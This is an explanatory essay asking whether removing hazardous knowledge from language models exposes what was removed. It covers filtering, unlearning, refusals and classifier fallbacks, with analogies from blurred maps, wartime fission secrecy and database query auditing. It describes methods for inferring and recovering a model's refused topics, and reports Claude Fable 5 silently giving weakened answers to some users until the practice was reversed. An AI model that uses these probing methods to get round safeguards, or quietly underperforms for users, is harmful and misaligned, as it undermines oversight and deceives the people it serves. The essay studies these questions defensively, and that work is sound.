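# Does Removing Hazardous Knowledge from an AI Model Reveal What Was Removed?

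## How hazardous knowledge is kept out of a model and what outsiders can see

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on an enormous collection of human writing. Most of what it learns is harmless or useful, but a small part is hazardous knowledge, which is true information that could help someone cause serious harm, for instance with biological weapons or attacks on computer systems. Developers try to stop their models from supplying this knowledge. Here, "removal" means any measure with that purpose, whether it keeps the knowledge from entering the model, erases it later, or leaves it in the model behind a barrier.

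Removing hazardous knowledge from a model may draw attention to what was removed, because a model that handles all of a science well except for one area may make that area stand out. An outsider might notice a trace, meaning an observable difference which shows that a removal took place. The outsider might then work out the removal's location, meaning the subject it covered. The worst outcome would be reconstruction, the recovery of some or all of the removed content. An outsider who finds a trace may still be unable to identify the location, and knowing the location is far from enough to recover the content.

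The broad areas of hazardous knowledge that developers restrict are already public. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, listing the areas that trigger its safeguards. They include offensive cybersecurity and much of the biology that could be used for either medicine or weapons. Outsiders gain little by confirming that list, so the important question is whether a removal reveals anything more specific than the developer has already announced.

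### How a model comes to know things

During training, a language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns facts because they improve its predictions. For example, a sentence that ends with a person's birthplace is hard to complete without knowing the birthplace. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) relies on this in its experiments, which train models on made-up biographies designed so that a model can predict certain tokens well only if it has learned the facts.

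Experiments with *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing facts from training text into a model, showed that a model keeps learning some facts and forgetting others throughout its training. Every model therefore has gaps that nobody planned. Models can also pick up knowledge from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was trained on English documents but still learned basic French, apparently from occasional French phrases in them. Once a model has learned something, the knowledge isn't stored in one place in the weights that the developer can delete. Rathi and Radford think this is why attempts to remove a capability after training so often disappoint.

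### Four kinds of removal

To see how the methods differ, suppose a developer wants to remove the recipe for velmer, a fictional drink, from a model that also knows a lot about beer, wine and cider.

A developer could start with data filtering, which means leaving selected documents out of the training data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers did this at Anthropic. A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, scored each document for harmfulness. The researchers dropped every document above a chosen threshold and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) first searched for listed keywords, which takes less computation, and sent only the documents with two or more hits to the classifier. Their stricter version skipped the classifier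 and dropped every document the keyword search had caught, more than 8% of those in the main stage of training. They chose to filter too much rather than too little, so such a model also misses a good deal of harmless knowledge. Filtering this broadly suits the method, which seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

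The result looks like ordinary ignorance from outside. The model was never trained on text about velmer, so it answers from what it learned about other drinks. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed medical text from the training data of small models, then asked the models common health questions. One answer was circular, blaming red eye on factors "such as a red eye". Another got stuck on the word "bacteria". Others were fluent but false, such as the suggestion that dry lips may be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. An outsider would surely notice the stuck answer, but the fluent falsehoods are much harder to interpret because models with nothing removed also make things up.

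Unlearning starts later, from a finished model, and changes it so that it no longer shows the selected knowledge. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning*, state the aim formally. Let D be the training data, A the training procedure and Dₑ the part of the data to erase. Training produces the model M = A(D), and an unlearning method U should then satisfy

U(M, D, Dₑ) ≃ A(D \ Dₑ)

where D \ Dₑ is the data without the selected part and ≃ means that the two models are practically the same. In words, the altered model should match one that had never read the selected text. A developer can meet this standard exactly by retraining from scratch without that text. This is exact unlearning, and it leaves the same ordinary ignorance as data filtering. It also costs as much as building the model again, which is why most research looks for shortcuts.

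Some of the best-known shortcuts for language models are not designed to meet the formal standard. In a method called RMU, the developer trains the model further to preserve its internal activity on permitted text and push its activity on unwanted text toward a random direction. Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues tested alongside filtering, turns the activity on unwanted text away from its original direction to scramble the processing. A model that had never read about velmer would process the word normally, as the name of an unfamiliar drink. An outsider may therefore see a missing or garbled answer where an ignorant model would have guessed. The difference can be clear enough to detect from models' text alone, as Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*.

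Training a model to refuse does not erase its knowledge. The developer shows the model examples of requests it should decline, and the model learns to explicitly refuse questions about velmer, which outsiders can easily see. Rathi and Radford taught their medically ignorant models to refuse health questions, and the models trained with medical words blanked out refused about twice as often as an unfiltered model given the same refusal training. A refusal is therefore good evidence of what the developer wanted the model to decline, but poor evidence that the model knows the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released in September 2026, also describes a refusal boundary that becomes more conservative for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, so two people who ask the same question may get different responses.

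The last method leaves the model unchanged and adds a separate classifier that checks requests and sometimes answers. When the classifier detects a restricted subject, the system blocks the exchange or hands it to a less capable model. The handover is called a fallback. Claude Fable 5 currently uses one and notifies the user of the switch. Classifiers, like data filters, tend to cover more than the hazard itself. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a deliberate safety margin, in which the classifier also catches requests that are very likely harmless.

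Developers usually combine several of these methods in one product, which makes the outsider's task harder. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has classifiers in addition to its own refusals, so OpenAI switched off the production safeguards to measure how well the model itself resists attempts to get around those refusals. Ordinary users can't switch off the safeguards to test the model this way.

### What an outsider can observe

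How much of this an outsider can tell apart depends on their access to the model. Researchers who study AI auditing distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out these levels for specialists who test models on a developer's behalf, but they apply equally to anyone else who examines a model from outside.

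Most people can only type requests into a chat window and read the replies, which is the simplest form of black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that someone with only this access cannot study the input and output filters separately from the model. If the question about velmer produces nothing useful, the cause may be filtered training data, a trained refusal, a classifier, an instruction from the company that runs the service, or an ordinary gap in the model's knowledge. Sometimes a notice in the product identifies the cause, but otherwise the user has to guess.

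Output probabilities give an evaluator more detail than a chat window, which shows only one answer. The model computes a probability for every possible token at each step, and Charnock and colleagues count access to these numbers as grey-box access. An evaluator with this access can read the probabilities directly instead of estimating them by asking the same question again and again. In the velmer case, two models might both name honey as the main ingredient, one with near certainty and the other barely preferring honey to apples. Their single chat replies would look identical, but their probabilities would differ. Charnock and colleagues warn that an outsider may also be able to use the probabilities to infer a model's size and parts of its architecture.

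An outsider who has a model's weights can inspect its internal activity and train it further. This is called white-box access, and anyone can get it for an open-weight model, which the developer offers for download. A separate classifier gives no protection here, because it runs on the developer's computers and need not be included with the weights. The effects of data filtering, unlearning and trained refusals are built into the weights, and filtering is particularly appealing because it does not depend on the developer keeping control of the model. OpenAI filtered the training data of its open-weight gpt-oss models for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge.

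Rathi and Radford trained a simple detector on each model's internal activity to separate medical from non-medical tokens. It did only slightly worse on the filtered models than on the unfiltered one, and the difference shrank as the models grew. When the detector had to make a finer distinction, between neurology and infectious disease, it did clearly worse on the filtered models. A filtered model therefore seems to still distinguish the missing subject from other subjects, but to lose much of the detail within it. This does not show that outsiders could discover what was removed by examining the weights, because the researchers trained their detector on text they had already labeled as medical. An outsider who did not know which subject to look for would have no such labels.

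An outsider may learn the most from access to two versions of the same model, one with the removal and one without. If everything else is equal, any systematic difference between them comes from the removal. Researchers measure removal this way, and O'Brien and colleagues published filtered and unfiltered models side by side so that others could study the effects. This kind of access is possible at any level of the scale, since a person can compare two versions through a chat window alone. Charnock and colleagues' list of possible access for evaluators includes a version without safety training, copies from different points in training, and the ability to turn classifiers on and off. Commercial pairs exist too. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some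 areas. The general public more often sees an old release and its successor, which differ in so many other ways that a change in one subject is weak evidence of removal.

A developer's documents can also reveal what was removed from a model. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to information about how a developer built and deployed a system. A list of excluded topics, for example, would show outsiders what was removed without their having to test the model. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what leading companies had published about their filtering and found no precise account of what the companies had filtered, how much, or how. They released their own models and code but withheld their dataset of filtered text.

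### Failed removal and revealing removal

Most research on removal is about whether a determined person can still get the knowledge out. What a removal discloses is a separate question. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) write in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* that even if nobody can retrieve the knowledge by asking for it, an outsider may still infer what the developer chose to unlearn. This inference, they add, can expose the developer's internal policies as well as sensitive training data.

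Removing knowledge completely can still reveal what was removed. Suppose the developer retrains the model without a single mention of velmer, and the model then describes every other drink from the same valley in detail. No one could recover the recipe from the model, but a well-informed reader could notice that velmer was missing. Conversely, if a filter misses a handful of documents, the model would give the recipe to anyone who asked, but no refusal or odd silence would prompt anyone to ask. A weakness can also have no bearing on disclosure. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered well when the relevant passage came with the question. This limits the protection that filtering offers, but it doesn't show whether an outsider could have told that the data had been filtered.

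Developers have some choice about how visible a removal is, and hiding it has drawbacks. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts how Fable 5 at first silently gave worse answers to people who wanted help training frontier language models. Critics objected that this made Anthropic's releases hard to trust, and the company soon began openly switching those users to a weaker model instead. The restricted subject stayed the same, but the open switch gave users a clear sign of the removal.

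Census offices have faced a similar problem for much longer. They must publish tables detailed enough to be useful without exposing the people they counted, and a reader may be able to work out an omitted number from the numbers around it. Statisticians have studied how to hide such numbers and how to recover them for half a century, with more precision than research on language models has yet achieved.

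## What a gap can tell an outsider

A missing number in a census table or a missing subject in a language model can show an outsider that something was removed, where it was removed from, what it was, or that a guess the outsider already had is right.

### Four disclosures

Suppose someone takes one recipe out of a cookbook before lending the book to a neighbor. The neighbor notices that the page numbers jump from 46 to 49. If the recipes are in no particular order, the jump shows only that something was removed.

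If the recipes are in alphabetical order, with plum tart on page 46 and quince jelly on page 49, the neighbor also learns that the missing dish's name falls between those two. This rules out most dishes but still leaves many.

The neighbor needs more than the gap to learn what the missing recipe said. The cookbook ends with a shopping list for a Sunday lunch of three dishes, including the missing one. The neighbor crosses off everything the other two dishes need, and whatever is left must be for the missing dish. This gives the neighbor some of the ingredients but not the method. The ingredients came from a list the owner forgot to remove, and the missing pages contributed very little.

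A gap can also strengthen a guess. Another neighbor has suspected for years that the family's secret recipe is its pumpkin bread, and the missing pages are where that recipe would have been. Potato soup would have been there too, so the neighbor can't be certain, but the guess is now more likely to be right. Developers could easily overlook this kind of disclosure, because a test won't reveal it unless the tester starts with a guess.

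### Attention hazards and signaling hazards

Much of the vocabulary for discussing harm from knowledge comes from *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011). He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may "cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He distinguishes several ways information can travel. Specific details, such as a blueprint, create a data hazard. A general idea can create an idea hazard without any details, and sometimes it is enough to learn that something is possible.

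An attention hazard arises when someone merely draws attention to especially potent or relevant ideas or data, even if they are already known. Bostrom reasons that a person who wants to do harm has countless options and must search long for the best one, so anything that narrows the search helps them. Concealment can also narrow it. "Clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire", Bostrom writes, because an adversary who discovers the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. One example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

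Bostrom uses "signaling hazard" for the risk that words or actions will reveal "some hidden quality of the sender". Serious academics, for instance, may avoid a subject that attracts crackpots because they fear looking like crackpots themselves. A removal reveals what the developer considers dangerous, and the concern of Deepak and colleagues about exposing internal policies is close to a signaling hazard. The more serious worry is an attention hazard, the risk that an outsider will start looking into the removed subject.

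Bostrom set out to catalogue the ways information can do harm, without estimating how common or serious they are. We need cases to estimate that, and some of the clearest come from maps.

### Blurred sites and invented farmland

Yandex Maps, Russia's main mapping service, once blurred selected sites in Israel and Turkey beyond recognition. *Widespread Blurring of Satellite Images Reveals Secret Facilities*, a 2018 post from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), lists more than 300 sites found by searching both countries for blurry patches. They range from airfields and bunkers to small, nondescript buildings inside city blocks. FAS thinks the two governments almost certainly asked for the blurring.

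The blurs on Yandex's map were obvious, and they marked each site's location precisely because their edges followed its perimeter. They didn't show what was there, such as whether a building was a barracks or an office, so the author had to turn to Google Earth, which showed the same places less sharply but without the blurs. Yandex's map also confirmed a guess the author had made from other data, that four places were Israeli air-defense batteries, because Yandex had blurred all four.

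FAS goes further and claims that the blurring revealed every significant military facility in both countries. The map can't support this, because a facility that Yandex didn't blur would not be on the list.

A different restriction on images of Israel gave away much less. At the time, American law generally kept American companies from publishing images of the country with a resolution better than two meters. Parked cars in downtown Jerusalem were barely visible, but no building stood out from its neighbors. The restriction also gave everyone a worse picture of Jerusalem, including people with no interest in military sites.

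Yandex responded to the publicity by pointing out that its blurring in Israel followed the government's own public map. A follow-up by the same author, FAS's *Israel’s Official Map Replaces Military Bases with Fake Farms and Deserts*, examined that map. The government had deleted whole facilities and usually put farmland or desert in their place. In principle, invented terrain need not leave any trace, but the mapmakers had covered two neighboring sites with identical patches of farmland and filled another with distinctively colored desert copied from five kilometers away. They had painted over some other sites in black or white.

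This is good evidence that a careless distortion can be as conspicuous as a gap, but weaker evidence about careful distortions. That is because the author had just compiled a list of sensitive sites and could look them up, and because an article about fakes would not include a convincing one that nobody had reason to check.

FAS calls the censorship needless because anyone could already see these places on Google Earth. This can still be consistent with the complaint that blurring revealed them, if the useful information was which places were blurred. Anyone could look at any building in Israel or Turkey, but Yandex had marked the 300 or so that someone wanted to hide. This closely matches Bostrom's description of an attention hazard, including the point that the information is already "known."

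### The missing fission papers

An older and more famous case involves nuclear fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei that makes a nuclear bomb possible. In the usual telling, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals in 1942 and found that papers on fission had stopped appearing. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

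The historian Alex Wellerstein's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013) supports the first half of this story and adds that Flyorov noticed in particular that nobody was citing his own paper. He had helped discover a new form of fission in 1940, so he knew it should have drawn a response. A reader without that expectation might not have noticed that anything was missing.

American physicists had arranged the silence themselves, as the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) describes. A first attempt in 1939 failed when a French group decided to publish its results. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit began asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee let the harmless ones through and held back the rest.

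Accounts differ on when atomic papers stopped appearing, so this gap had no clear boundary, unlike a blurred patch on a map. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) dates their disappearance to the end of 1940. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, by the economist Vladimir Shamberg (2001), places it after the fall of 1941. The German chemist Otto Hahn, held in England in 1945, remarked that British and American journals had published nothing on uranium fission since January 1940.

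The Germans had faced the same silence as Flyorov during the war and apparently drew no conclusion from it. Wellerstein finds that German scientists believed their own uranium research was well ahead of everyone else's and did little to check. Flyorov also relied on more than the silence. A lack of papers could have meant that physicists had dropped the subject, as they had in the Soviet Union, where fission research stopped in 1941 because most physicists had moved to other war work.

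It is disputed whether Flyorov's inference made any difference. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, summarizing the historian David Holloway's standard history of the Soviet bomb for The New York Review of Books in 1995, wrote that Flyorov was already pressing for uranium research and that the missing papers made him "even more determined". Flyorov wrote to Stalin in April 1942, but Peierls thought it unclear whether the letter alone would have changed anything. Shamberg dates the letter to the middle of the year and judges that it was not decisive. Stalin may never have seen it, according to the Nuclear Museum's short biography, *Georgy Flerov*.

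Moscow also had a much better source. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway says a Soviet agent had passed on a secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. The report arrived in October 1941, about six months before Flyorov's letter, and nobody acted on it. Stalin approved a research project only in September 1942, after intelligence about German work had arrived by another route. Kovalchuk and colleagues attribute the decision to the opinions of several scientists, backed by intelligence.

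The silence may have been more useful to a Soviet intelligence officer, Leonid Kvasnikov. Shamberg, drawing on a Russian book about Soviet spies, reports that Kvasnikov noticed it too and asked agents in four countries to find out where the uranium research was happening. If so, Kvasnikov learned from the gap which subject to investigate, but the agents had to find the content elsewhere.

### The argument in four premises

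These cases make it easier to state exactly why removing knowledge from an AI model might backfire. The argument needs four premises:

1. Removing hazardous knowledge leaves a trace that an outsider can notice.
2. The trace gives the outsider the location of the hazard.
3. From the location and the knowledge that remains, the outsider can work out the content.
4. The outsider could not have got as far without the trace.

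If all four premises are true, removing knowledge from a model helps people rebuild what the developer took out. Each premise is open to a serious objection.

To notice a trace, an outsider must distinguish a removal from the unplanned gaps and made-up answers found in any model. The outsider is in Flyorov's position, but without a paper of their own to look for. Removal is easier to recognize when a model openly refuses, because ignorance alone doesn't usually produce a refusal.

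A clear trace of removal may still point to an area too broad to be useful. Subjects don't have clear boundaries like the fences around the military bases that Yandex blurred on its satellite maps, and the safety margin around a hazard makes its edges even harder to find. An outsider who finds that a model is weak across much of biology learns little beyond what developers have already announced.

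Even an outsider who knows exactly where a gap is may not be able to work out what is missing. In 1940 the physicists Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured whether a certain material would work in a nuclear reactor, and their university's senior physicist persuaded Fermi to keep the answer secret. German physicists with excellent training and a laboratory investigated the same question, but they got the wrong answer and abandoned the material. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

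Reconstruction did succeed elsewhere in the same period. Holloway recounts in the Nuclear Museum interview that two Soviet physicists started from a paper Peierls had openly published, estimated how much material a bomb would need, and came close to the secret British figure. So the remaining knowledge can sometimes be enough, at least for experts of that caliber. But no gap had prompted them; they were already working on the problem when the paper came out.

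Their success therefore also illustrates the objection to the last premise, that an outsider may have a better way to get the same knowledge. The military sites were visible on Google Earth, and the British report had reached Moscow before Flyorov wrote to Stalin. A trace adds little for someone who already has the knowledge or knows where to find it, but it could matter more to someone who has the skill to use the knowledge and doesn't know where to start looking.

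Refuting the third premise would remove the worry that an outsider could work out the missing content from what remains in the model, but the gap could still be an attention hazard. Noticing it might prompt the outsider to look for the content in a library or another model, much as the silence prompted Kvasnikov to turn to his agents.

### A thousand topics

The size of that effect depends partly on how many harmless topics also have gaps. Suppose an outsider can ask a model about 1,000 topics, 10 of them hazardous. The outsider can see every gap but doesn't know which topics are hazardous, so a topic picked at random from the 1,000 has a 1% chance of being hazardous.

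If a developer removes the 10 hazardous topics along with 10 harmless ones, half of the 20 gaps correspond to hazardous topics. If the developer removes 190 harmless topics instead, only 5% of the 200 gaps do. However, removing that many also makes the model less useful, because it loses nearly a fifth of all the harmless topics.

The arithmetic is less favorable when the outsider already has a guess. Let p be the outsider's initial confidence that a particular topic is hazardous, and f the share of harmless topics that the developer removed. If the developer removed every hazardous topic and picked the harmless ones at random, then finding a gap at that topic raises the outsider's confidence to

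p / (p + (1 − p)f)

For someone with no special knowledge, p is 1%, and the formula gives the same 50% and 5% as before. The table adds a second outsider, who starts out 30% confident about one topic. It also shows how many topics a person with no guess would have to investigate, on average, before reaching a hazardous one.

| What the outsider sees | Chance that a gap is hazardous | Topics to investigate | Confidence in a 30% guess |
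|---|---|---|---|
| No visible gaps | 1% (any topic) | 91 | 30% |
| Gaps at 10 hazardous and 10 harmless topics | 50% | 2 | 98% |
| Gaps at 10 hazardous and 190 harmless topics | 5% | 18 | 69% |

Removing more harmless topics works well against the outsider who has no guess, though searching 18 topics is still much shorter than searching 91. It works less well against the outsider who starts with a guess, whose confidence in it more than doubles even when the developer has removed 190 useful topics. The example assumes that the outsider can recognize a hazardous topic after investigating it, which may be the hardest part in practice.

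A model's ordinary ignorance could provide some of this cover. If the model already knew nothing about 180 harmless topics, the developer would need to remove only 10 more to reach the same 5%, as long as outsiders could not tell the removed topics from those the model had never learned. If the model refused to discuss the 20 removed topics but gave poor answers on the other 180, outsiders could tell them apart, and the chance would go back up to 50%.

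## Why a refusal is itself an answer

A refusal can reveal the answer to a question, as well as the fact that a developer removed the topic. Suppose a child asks whether a birthday present is a book, a kite or a bicycle. The parent says no to the book, no to the kite and "I'm not telling you" to the bicycle. The child now knows the present is a bicycle. The parent could have kept the secret by refusing to answer any of the three questions.

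In 2005, database security researchers worked out under what conditions a refusal leaks a secret in this way. Their result helps explain a dispute in June 2026 over whether Claude Fable 5 should tell its users when it is holding back.

### Denials that depend on the data

Suppose a company keeps a database of its employees' sick days. Analysts may ask for the total or the largest number in any group, but they mustn't learn any one person's number. Answers that are harmless separately can reveal someone's number when combined. In query auditing, a program called an auditor therefore checks each new request against everything the analyst has already learned, then either answers truthfully or denies the request.

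When all the answers have already been released, the auditor only has to check whether they determine anyone's exact number. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2013), in *Denials leak information*, a paper first presented in 2005, showed that running the same check on each new request, and denying any that would determine someone's number, fails to protect people. The analyst also sees the denials and can work out the reason for them.

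Suppose four employees have taken a, b, c and d sick days. An analyst who already knows that the largest of the four numbers is 9 asks for the largest of a, b and c. If the answer is 9, the auditor can safely give it, because any of the three could be the person with 9 days and d could be anything up to 9. If the answer is 6, the auditor can't give it, because it would reveal that d is 9. So the auditor denies the request only when d is 9 and the other three are lower. An analyst who knows how the auditor works can therefore conclude from the denial that d is 9, and the only number that stays hidden is the 6, which didn't need protection.

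A single denial can expose several people. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give an example in which three people's numbers add up to 15 and the auditor then denies a request for the largest. If the largest were 7, the other two could be 4 and 4 or 6 and 2, and nobody could tell which person had the 7. The answer would reveal someone's number only if it were 5, because all three numbers would then have to be 5. The denial therefore reveals all three.

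A denial can reveal more once a later query is answered. In another of Shmatikov's examples, every number lies between 0 and 100, and nobody may learn a number to within 1. The auditor denies a request for the sum of the first two, which shows that both are very close to 0 or both are very close to 100. The analyst then asks for the sum of the second and third and gets the answer 50. The second number can't be close to 100, so the first two must be close to 0 and the third close to 50. An auditor that doesn't track its own denials would have no reason to withhold that answer.

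### Denials that anyone could predict

The solution is for the auditor not to look at the secret data when deciding whether to refuse a request. Kenthapadi and colleagues call an auditor simulatable if an outsider who knows only the earlier requests and answers could reach the same decision. The analyst could have predicted such an auditor's refusal, so the refusal reveals nothing about the data.

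Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact. Let h be the earlier requests and answers, q the new request and x one possible version of the secret data. After a denial, the analyst's probability for x becomes

P(x | h, q, denied) = P(x | h) × P(denied | h, q, x) / P(denied | h, q)

A simulatable auditor uses only h and q to decide whether to deny a query, so the chance of a denial is the same for every x that fits the earlier answers. The last two terms therefore cancel, and a denial doesn't change the analyst's probability for x.

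In the sick-day example, a simulatable auditor considers every set of four numbers whose largest is 9. In some of these sets only d is 9, and an answer would expose it, so the auditor denies the request whatever the real numbers are. The analyst could have reasoned the same way, so they learn nothing from the denial.

The drawback is that the simulatable auditor also refuses requests when answering would have been harmless. If exactly one of the four people took 9 days, and each is equally likely to be that person, the answer would expose d only one time in four, so the auditor refuses, on average, three harmless requests for each dangerous one.

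Suppose the company records only whether each employee took any sick leave, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and an analyst asks for the total in some group. As Shmatikov points out, a total equal to the size of the group would show that everyone in it took leave. This could happen with any group, so an auditor that allowed for every possible set of data would have to refuse every request for a total. If it looked at the real data instead, it could answer most requests, but its refusals would again leak information.

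Kenthapadi and colleagues showed that useful simulatable auditors exist. They built one for requests about the largest number in a group, aiming to stop anyone from learning a value exactly. For sums, they used a definition of privacy that also covers partial exposure, requiring that an answer not greatly change the probability that a person's number lies within some small range.

Later work on other systems reached a similar solution. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* considers a rule that rejects a question if the answer would leave an attacker more than 15% confident of a secret, such as someone's age. If the system applied the rule only to the real age, a rejection could give information away, so it applies the rule to every possible age. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) instead uses an auditor that works out everything each denial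 reveals and takes this into account when judging later requests. The auditor has to do this accounting before it issues a denial, since one denial was enough to expose d.

### Why random denials don't fix the leak

Simulatable denial has significant drawbacks. An alternative is to keep the original auditor and have it also deny some harmless requests at random. A denial would then still be evidence that d is 9, but no longer proof.

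Suppose again that exactly one of the four people took 9 days, so the analyst starts out 25% confident that it was the fourth. If the auditor denies every dangerous request and a share r of the harmless ones, a denial raises that confidence to

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75r)

This is the same formula as for removed topics, with random denials in place of harmless removals. The table also shows what happens if the analyst makes the same request five times and the auditor makes a fresh random choice each time.

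| Share of harmless requests denied | Confidence that d is 9 after one denial | After five denials in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 77% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 40% | 91% |
| 90% | 27% | 36% |
| 100% | 25% | 25% |

The leak disappears only in the last row, where the auditor denies every request of this kind, just as the simulatable auditor does. An auditor could repeat its first random choice each time a question is asked, which would keep the analyst in the middle column. But it would have to recognize the same question in different words. That may be manageable for a database that accepts only a few kinds of request, but it is much harder for a chatbot that accepts ordinary language.

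### Broad categories and secret lists

For a language model's refusals, too, it helps to ask whether the user could have predicted the refusal without knowing anything secret.

Suppose a developer wants to protect the recipe for velmer, the fictional drink, which is one of 50 made in the same valley. If the developer publishes nothing and the model refuses only questions about velmer, anyone who asks about all 50 drinks will get exactly one refusal and learn which recipe the developer is protecting. If the developer instead announces that the model won't explain how to make any drink from the valley, users can predict all 50 refusals and learn nothing from them. The model then withholds 49 harmless recipes and the announcement draws attention to the valley, but the developer can decide in advance how much to reveal.

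How much a refusal reveals also depends on what triggers it. If a filter blocked the model's draft answer only when the recipe in it was correct, a refusal would confirm a user's guess, much as the denial confirmed that d was 9. A filter triggered by the subject of the question would block right and wrong guesses alike, so a refusal wouldn't show whether the guess was right.

The theory applies only imperfectly to AI classifiers. Kenthapadi and colleagues could prove their result because a database auditor applies exact rules to exact numbers. A classifier learns its rule from examples, and nobody can predict from a published category how it will handle every borderline request. Fable's classifiers also check files, search results and other material the model reads, so Anthropic's help page warns that a block may have nothing to do with what the user typed. Classifiers' refusals are therefore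 less predictable than simulatable ones, but also harder to interpret.

### How much of the list outsiders can recover

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tried to recover every topic that a model refuses to discuss, a task they call refusal discovery. To check their results against a known list, they used Tulu-3-8B, a small open model whose published safety training data covers 36 topics. The abstract reports that the audit recovered 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, though the paper's breakdown by category adds up to 30. The researchers had more control over the exchange than an ordinary chat window gives, but their method did not rely on the training data.

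Simply asking the model which topics it refuses revealed 28 of the 36, only slightly fewer than the more sophisticated method found, and took fewer prompts. Both methods found every topic in the categories for harmful language, malicious uses, misinformation and privacy. Most of the topics they missed had little to do with danger, such as requests for the model to share a dream.

These topics are broad, and many are ones anyone would expect a chatbot to refuse. The experiment is good evidence that outsiders can recover a model's broad refusal categories, but much weaker evidence that they could find a narrow secret within one.

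The same paper's audit of DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, comes closer to finding a secret list. It uncovered refusals on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party that simply asking the model had not revealed. The AI company Perplexity had retrained a version of the model to remove this censorship and found none in its own tests, but Rager and colleagues still found such refusals in a compressed copy of the retrained version. They had no complete list of DeepSeek's refused topics, so it is unclear what share they recovered.

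Rager and colleagues want refusal discovery to help outsiders hold developers to account. This complicates any plan to make refusals harder to find, because a developer that can hide a list of hazards can do the same with forbidden political opinions.

### What Claude Fable 5 withheld

Anthropic used both broad, visible restrictions and a narrow, invisible one when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes the visible ones. Requests flagged for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or suspected distillation (using one model's output to train another) went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, and the user was notified.

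Anthropic deliberately made the biology restriction too broad. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons, but it was no longer certain that this was enough, because it worried about well-resourced attackers and its models had become better at real scientific work. To release Fable 5 quickly, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to the older model.

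Fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions overall, but much more often in some kinds of work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, reports that Fable 5 triggered a safety fallback in 20.9% of its attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of realistic coding tasks. A fallback was therefore weak evidence that a request was anywhere near a real hazard.

The original version of that 319-page document also described the silent restriction on help with developing frontier language models. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). One example of the restricted work is building the systems that train such models. Anthropic would weaken the answers by, for example, changing the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity. The company estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic,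 concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. The policy and the restricted subject were public to anyone who read far enough into the document, but users couldn't tell when Anthropic was applying the policy to them.

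Objections began within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected several for Fortune in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling" and Anthropic "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, warned that the policy would hold back people who use AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

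Some of these complaints are about the restriction itself, so a notice on the screen wouldn't resolve them. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, arguing that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to stop others from using its models this way. But Mowshowitz also considered the secrecy a serious mistake.

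Anthropic replaced the silent weakening with a visible fallback within 48 hours. A spokesperson apologized and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 would also receive a reason for each refusal.

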